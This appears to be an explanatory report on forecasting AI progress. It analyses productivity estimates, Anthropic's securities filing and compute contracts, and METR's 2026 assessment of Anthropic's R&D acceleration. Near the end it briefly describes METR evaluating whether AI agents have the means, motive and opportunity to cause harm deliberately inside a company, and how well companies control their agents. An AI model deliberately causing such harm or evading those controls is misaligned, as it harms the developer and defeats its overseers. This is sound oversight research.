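If coding took half of their time, the result is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa argues that the result would still be about 2.75 if the other half of the job were the bottleneck and extra code were of little use. In that case, Kwa reasons, researchers would have moved time from coding to the rest of the job, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster. Kwa also notes that AI may help less with important code than with trivial code, which would lower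 the figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. The central estimate is about 2.5.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for those extra lines would lower the speed-up to about two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6.

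Greenblatt had reached almost the same figure in April without using the code data. Anthropic had polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the real benefit was equivalent to everyone working 1.55 times as fast. Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it seemed to favor an estimate closer to 1.5 than to four.

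People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they needed by an average of 40 percentage points.

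A forecaster mainly needs to know how much faster AI improves. Greenblatt estimates that the pace of research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. On these estimates, making staff U times as fast with compute unchanged would multiply the pace of AI progress by ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓.

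| Basis | Speed-up of staff | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's formula with Rush's corrections | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.2 |

So writing eight times as much code speeds up progress by perhaps 20% to 40%. These estimates are for spring 2026 and are probably out of date, since METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

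Incentives can also push a company's figures down. In the system card that reported the fourfold poll result, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its overall progress by well under a factor of two, its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An assessor should suspect that this figure is too low, because it kept Anthropic below a safety threshold, and that the productivity figure is too high, because a high one helps to sell Claude.

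### Private forecasts or promotion

There is good evidence that some of these statements reflect what companies really expect. Engadget reported that Altman called the two research goals the "core thrust of our research program", and MIT Technology Review found that OpenAI had refocused its research on them, according to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*. A company is unlikely to refocus its research just for publicity. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. Outsiders who believed him learned of the acceleration about two months before METR published its estimate.

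But the speakers also had much to gain. OpenAI announced its goals on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Ambitious dates can also attract researchers who want to work at the company that gets there first. According to Quartz, Amodei's January essay read partly as a positioning statement. Warnings that powerful AI is near also support Anthropic's case for regulation. Greenblatt worries more about a reluctance to admit mistakes than about Amodei's overoptimism.

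A forecast can be both sincere and good for fundraising. Incentives probably matter most in determining which forecasts outsiders hear. An executive who expects the next model to be excellent has good reason to say so, while one who expects a disappointment can stay silent. Public statements are therefore likely to be more optimistic than the full set of private forecasts, even if every speaker is honest. Statements made under securities law deserve more trust because misleading investors can have legal consequences.

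The record is too short for a formula, but it suggests treating the stated date for a broad milestone, such as powerful AI, as the early end of the range. A company is more likely to meet its date for a goal that it defines and judges itself. An assessor should therefore forecast separately whether OpenAI will have announced an automated researcher by March 2028 and whether the system will by then have passed a test written in advance. The announcement is considerably more likely.

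## Reading securities filings and investor disclosures

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must cover subjects set by law, including ones an executive could decline to discuss in an interview, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, and its filings are the most detailed public account so far of an AI developer's plans for computing capacity.

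### What a company must disclose

Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company registers its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of the form, the prospectus, goes to buyers and describes the business, its main risks and its financial results, with audited annual accounts. The company attaches its important contracts as exhibits. SEC rules also require the company to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its finances, and large payments it has promised to make. Outsiders have a total for Anthropic's computing contracts because of that last requirement.

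Lawyers call a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company has no general duty to disclose every material fact, and no rule specifically requires it to disclose loss curves, training schedules or the scores of unreleased models. But it can't omit a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In exhibits to its filings, it may black out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps private.

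Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas investors suing over a statement in an interview generally have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), so buyers were to pay about $81 billion, which is also the most they could recover under Section 11.

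Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that the SEC has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy and that the preliminary version may change. The quarterly figures Anthropic added in November are unaudited.

The public can also see a filing months after the SEC does, because a company can submit a draft confidentially and only has to publish it 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft on 1 June and published the S-1 on 26 October. PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI filed on 8 June. If that was also a confidential draft, the SEC's staff may have been reading about OpenAI's contracts for six months while outsiders relied on leaks.

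### Forecasts in a prospectus

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors normally can't win damages over a forecast that proves wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings. The law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it did not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Even without this protection, courts often dismiss claims about forecasts that came with specific warnings, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

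A company in this position has good reason to give few numbers and many warnings. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can easily add a warning, so an added warning is weak evidence that the company expects the event. A change to an existing warning is more informative, because somebody had a reason to make it.

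The 1995 law can protect forecasts that Anthropic makes outside the offering once it is a listed company. Its quarterly reports and investor calls may therefore contain more numerical forecasts than the prospectus did.

### What Anthropic told investors about coming models

Anthropic's S-1 filing gives no scores or release dates for future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. This is largely because securities law protects buyers of shares, so an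 assessor of public risks can't take comfort from a risk's absence from a prospectus.

The most useful passage for a forecaster concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, compares three versions of the passage.

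| Filed | Could Anthropic spot an acceleration in time? | Had it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice only afterwards | It had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 2 November | In the past it had noticed only afterwards | It "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | Same as on 2 November | Yes |

Anthropic said it made the November decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a finished model, while the decision relied on a forecast.

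This is probably the best public evidence of any developer's private forecast. Anthropic made the statement eight days before the registration took effect, when an error could have been expensive. It also had a reason not to make it, because meeting the threshold brings extra duties under its own policy. But investors may like to hear that progress is speeding up. METR, which had seen internal data, had already said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July.

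Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how far above a doubling it expected to go, or when. An assessor can infer from the passage that the company expects at least twice the baseline pace. Doubling the slope of the most recent public scores would be a mistake, because those scores already include some of the acceleration.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who read only the October filing, or only the company's news, would have missed it. Running each amendment through a program that marks every change from the previous version can help catch such disclosures.

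### The contracts behind the $895 billion

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first amendment put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. The total combines commitments with very different terms. Most of the terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), with Google's minimum updated from the amendment.

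| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

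The first three are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the chips idle. They total $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calls this a firm floor, although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

The SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the initial commitment periods end in January and March 2027, so both contracts could be over by the end of June. Seven months at the full rate would cost about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the headline amount. SpaceXAI also develops competing models, so it could cancel when Anthropic most wants the chips.

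Adding up announcements can count the same chips twice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which the company pays $125.2 billion over five years to lease equipment in data centres that partners run for it. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion in financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these notes pay the rent on chips, so adding the $42 billion to the rent would count part of the equipment twice.

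Totals from different dates are also hard to compare. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted just over $180 billion of commitments in September from the company's own announcements. Forlini's total from the first filing was $542–567 billion, which included an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity in 2028–2031 that Anthropic left out of its table of contractual commitments. Two days later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. By 10 November it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of this apparent fivefold increase in about two months reflects better disclosure.

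### Turning dollars into chips

To convert a spending commitment into computing capacity, an assessor divides the money by the price of running one chip for an hour, then by the number of hours:

number of chips = commitments × share spent on compute / (price per chip-hour × hours)

Suppose that half of the $895 billion pays for compute, spread evenly over seven years, at $2 per chip-hour. Seven years have about 61,400 hours:

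$447.5 billion / ($2 × 61,400) ≈ 3.6 million chips running continuously

All three inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the other two at their central values.

| Input | Low case | Chips | High case | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on compute | 30% | 2.2 million | 90% | 6.6 million |
| Period | 12 years | 2.1 million | 4 years | 6.4 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $4 | 1.8 million | $1 | 7.3 million |
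| All three together | | 0.6 million | | 23 million |

The highest estimate is 36 times the lowest. Both extremes are unlikely, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction, but even one wrong assumption can halve or double the answer.

The filing helps with two of the inputs. "Substantially all" of the money is for compute and infrastructure, so half is probably too low, unless much of it pays for things that the hourly price doesn't include. And the spending isn't even. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest stretching to 2045. If all of it buys chip time at $2 an hour, the capacity looks like this:

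| Period | Spending per year | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | 4.0 million |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | 6.7 million |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | 1.7 million |

The numbers drop after 2030 because Anthropic hasn't signed most of the contracts for those years, so the drop isn't evidence that it expects to shrink. The near-term rows are more useful, and they are well above the 3.6 million from spreading half the money over seven years. The three cloud minimums alone, spread evenly over their remaining terms, come to about $36 billion a year, or 2.1 million chips.

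The hourly price per chip is the hardest input to estimate. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Newer chips also cost more per hour and do more work, so an assessor who assumed a fixed price of $2 would overestimate the number of new chips. At $2, the SpaceXAI contracts would pay for 2.1 million chips, and at $4 they would pay for half as many.

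Electric power provides a check on the estimates from dollars. If each chip needs 1,740 watts, including its share of servers and networks, a gigawatt runs about 575,000 chips, which cost roughly $10 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Together they would run 4.9 million such chips, in the same range as the dollar estimates.

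The Amazon contract by itself fits badly. Its minimum is about $11 billion a year, enough for about one gigawatt at that price. Perhaps Amazon's own chips are much cheaper, most of the capacity will arrive late, or Anthropic will pay far more than the minimum if it takes all five gigawatts. A minimum payment is only the least Anthropic will spend, so it can badly understate the capacity Anthropic plans to use.

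### How much of it is for training

Computing contracts cover serving customers as well as research, so applying these chip counts to a training run can give a badly wrong estimate. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 1.3 million chips for the quarter. If two thirds of the chips went to R&D and a third of those to one main run, as in the earlier example, the run would have had about 285,000 chips and used 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

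Judging by Kaplan's disclosure, that estimate is at least nine times too high for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Some of the error arises because Anthropic trained many of them earlier, when it had fewer chips. The main run may also get much less than a third of R&D compute.

The growth rate is more reliable, because an error in the price or the training share largely cancels out if it stays the same from year to year. The $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months is 3.2 times the second quarter's annualized rate of $22.4 billion. That ratio is close to the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic's compute spending, and further contracts would raise it. If R&D keeps its share, an assessor could reasonably expect Anthropic's researchers to have around three times as much capacity by autumn 2027.

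*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to keep paying for chips. If demand fell, Anthropic could use the spare capacity for training as long as its money lasted. If demand rose faster than expected, customers would compete with researchers for chips. Revenue could therefore fall short of expectations in the same quarter that training speeds up.

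Money is unlikely to limit Anthropic in the next year. Its own part of the share sale was worth about $79 billion before fees, more than everything due in that period, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand.

### Suppliers' filings

Companies that sell computing capacity also report to investors, but the largest deals are often the hardest to find. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Google reports its contract with Anthropic only as part of its total cloud backlog, the value of work that customers have ordered and Google hasn't yet delivered. Amazon's contract is similarly hard to isolate. SpaceX's prospectus listed its smaller contract separately, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

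That prospectus came out in May. By October, after several more deals, Anthropic expected its monthly payments to reach $3.1 billion, about two and a half times as much. Someone who read the supplier's filing would have learned about the contract five months before Anthropic's S-1, but would have badly underestimated how large it would become.

Supplier figures are useful for checking a developer's claims, but adding them to the developer's own commitments counts the same contracts twice. Adding a cloud company's capital spending can also double count, because the chips Amazon buys this year may be the ones Anthropic has promised to rent.

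### Leaked projections

Developers also give investors private forecasts, and some reach the press. Outsiders can rarely check these forecasts, but Anthropic's filings make it possible for one of them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary based on press reports, records that Anthropic had projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. The filed figures were $11.6 billion of revenue, 6% above the projection, and $974 million of operating profit, 74% above it. Profit is the small difference between revenue and costs, so a modest error in forecasting either can change it a lot.

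The previous summer, Anthropic had reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. That warning may still prove right despite the profitable second quarter, because the company had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's leaked projections have changed much more. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. In late 2025, Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. CNBC then reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The $600 billion is a spending target rather than a sum of deals, and it covers a different period from the $1.4 trillion, so OpenAI didn't necessarily cut its plans by more than half. Spread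 over 2026–2030, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, compared with about $106 billion a year for Anthropic's obligations through 2030. Anthropic has signed contracts for its amount, though it can cancel some of them, while OpenAI could lower its target at any time.

Revenue figures need the same care when an assessor uses them to guess how many chips serve customers. Anthropic said in May that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was $47 billion. Its actual revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, or only $32.6 billion at an annual rate, because that period included January, when sales were much lower. Developers also sell through cloud companies that keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer may report $100 and another $80 for the same amount of computing. An assessor who compared the two without adjusting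 would conclude that the first developer needs 25% more chips.

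## Getting access to a developer's internal data: METR at Anthropic

METR's researchers saw how well Anthropic's unreleased models performed, which investors could not learn from the company's filings. The filings did disclose how much Anthropic had promised to spend on chips. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the researchers studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR published this assessment on 5 November, along with a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

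### What METR saw

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for such work. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

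The data covered most of what a developer uses for its own forecasts. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes metrics on pretraining and RL, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. The researchers had evidence of how good Anthropic's best internal model was and what the company expected next.

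*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. So no one outside Anthropic has confirmed its estimate that safety work took about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July.

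### The estimate

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can clearly tell success from failure. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date T:

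before T: score = a + s₁t

after T: score = a + s₁T + s₂(t − T)

Here *t* is the date, *a* sets the starting level, and s₁ and s₂ are the points gained per year before and after the break. The acceleration is s₂ / s₁.

The result depends heavily on T. When Anthropic tried this in April 2026, putting the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. Putting the break at Opus 4.6 gave 67.4 points a year after it and a ratio of 4.28, because the second line then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR had about six more months of models, which makes the second line much steadier.

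When METR placed the break in the trend at October 2025, it found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the slope of the newer line on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic would gain about 17 points in the next year at 1.1 times the earlier pace, and about 44 points at 2.9 times. An outsider with only the AECI scores could not rule out that the pace had hardly changed. METR's confidence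 in a larger speed-up must come partly from evidence it could not publish.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would inflate the rivals' scores. Someone forecasting when any company will reach a given level should probably give 1.4 considerable weight, because part of Anthropic's rise could be catching up.

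METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than it appears. It could be lower if factors other than AI played a larger part, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. The best models already answer nearly everything correctly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far gains on such tests carry over to other work.

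### Adding unreleased models to the trend

If a model was never released, METR could place it on the chart using the date it became available to most Anthropic employees instead of a launch date.

An analyst has to be consistent about such dates. Suppose a developer gains a steady 15 points a year and releases every model two months after its staff get it. If the analyst dates the released models by launch and the newest, unreleased one by staff access, the newest score will appear 2.5 points too high for its date. One year after the break, the slope will look like 17.5 points a year instead of 15, a ratio of about 1.17, even though progress hasn't accelerated. Dating every model by staff access avoids this error, and also avoids underestimating progress when release gaps are getting longer.

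METR's chart labels the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3, Model 4 and so on. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that the two models in each pair are versions of the same pretrained model. Their scores are only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. An assessor should therefore not assume that every unreleased model is a generation ahead of the public ones.

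Adding the recent internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also ruled out a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, which the public scores alone had not. But dprkay shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. That figure is 1.69 if the faster pace starts ten weeks after staff first got Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect their research.

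| Interpretation | Pace compared with before | AECI points gained in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump at Mythos, then the old pace | 1.0 | 15 |
| A jump and a faster pace | 1.63 to 1.69 | 25 to 26 |
| A faster pace without a jump | 1.9 | 29 |

The gains are calculated from the earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Ruling out the first row raises the forecast by at least ten points, while choosing between the other two rows changes it by only three or four. The unreleased models therefore helped more to rule out the slowest interpretation than to settle the exact rate.

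dprkay suspects that the current pace really is about double, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old one. In that case progress is still speeding up, and even METR's line will turn out too low. There is also a less exciting possibility. Researchers tend to make new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and dprkay thinks this might push index scores towards straight lines whatever the true pattern is.

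Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's evidence from public models. They too found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, so this general finding does not depend on Anthropic's private data.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. METR says AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

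The Anthropic staff interviewed did not agree on an explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that appears in METR's report only as a "redacted non-AI factor", as dprkay noticed. Access to a developer therefore doesn't guarantee that somebody there has the answer.

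In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, checked what a doubling would require. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument has four steps:

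1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour.
3. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour.
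4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

Greenblatt's formula from the spring gives a lower figure, with staff working about 5.3 times as fast. The poll figure of 12 is probably too high. Greenblatt reduced the April poll figure from 4 to 1.55. Reducing 12 in the same proportion gives about 4.7, which corresponds to AI progress about 1.9 times as fast under the formula. The close match with METR's estimate is partly luck, because the inputs are guesses, but it suggests that a doubling is compatible with what employees report.

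*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. Counting it separately cuts AI's share to less than half. A rough version of the calculation uses the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both inputs grow by the same extra factor, labour accounts for 55% of the added progress on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share falls to 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

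METR's finding does not answer this objection, because it rules out faster growth only in *training* compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assumes, contrary to Tadepalli, that labour growth has accelerated and compute growth has not. Davidson concludes that researchers already make progress about twice as fast without running short of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks but not a later shortage.

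The disagreement affects the next forecast. If AI labour is the main cause, each better model should speed up the work on its successor. If much of the gain came from giving researchers extra chips, Anthropic has to keep increasing its chip supply at an unusual rate to sustain it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders should allow for both explanations.

### Two versions of the August risk report

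According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, which, as Brinsa recounts, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

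Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it left readers with a much wider range of possible speed-ups than the company had. Because Anthropic had put the speed-up at well under two in April, a careful outsider might have guessed 1.4 in August. From a starting rate of 15 AECI points a year, that guess implies about 21 points a year, while Anthropic's figure of 1.97 implies about 30. That figure was also just below two, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. When a developer reports that it is below a threshold, an assessor should ask for the estimate itself.

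METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the baseline for that threshold is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met in the securities filing, five days after METR's review.

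In the sixteen weeks between 15 July and METR's review, outsiders had little basis for estimating a speed-up near two. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was a better guide, giving a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz was unsurprised by METR's result and thinks that nobody who had taken the companies' public warnings seriously should have been surprised.

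Adjusting for the release gap would not have corrected this error. Knowing the score of Anthropic's best internal model improves a forecast's starting point, but the surprise was mainly how fast the scores were rising. The difference between a pace of 1.2 and a pace of 1.9 is about 11 points over a year.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions.

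METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. For instance, readers know that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop a further acceleration, but not which bottlenecks it examined.

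Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which could show a rival which methods are worth copying, but it is weaker for old or highly aggregated figures. On 4 December, a month after the assessment, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve, so its view of what is too sensitive to share can change quickly.

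Readers have to trust that Anthropic's records were accurate and complete, and that METR interpreted them well. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published scores. It may be stronger evidence that an acceleration exists, but METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An assessor should therefore keep METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 and not assume that the hidden evidence would narrow it.

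The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it still criticised them, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

In one of its harsher reviews of Anthropic, METR (2026) found that the automated-R&D section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer with only Anthropic's report would probably have disagreed with it.

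### The four-company pilot

METR had tried a different kind of access earlier in the year, in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR also reviewed non-public evidence on how well the companies could control their AI agents. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report.

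In the pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm inside a company. The means depend on the agents' abilities, so testing them can show an assessor how capable the best internal models are today. But the pilot covers a single month and was not designed to measure how fast any company was improving. At Anthropic in the autumn, METR had two years of scores and a forecast, but could not use the newest models.

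Terms have varied even within one company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. It asked for no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same, but if it had vetoed the review, readers would probably never have heard of it. METR expected different terms in future.

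| Work by METR, 2026 | What it could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, covering February and March | internal models, their reasoning, evidence on the control of agents | each company approved the non-public evidence |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration, November | internal scores, training metrics, forecasts, interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could reveal that it had |

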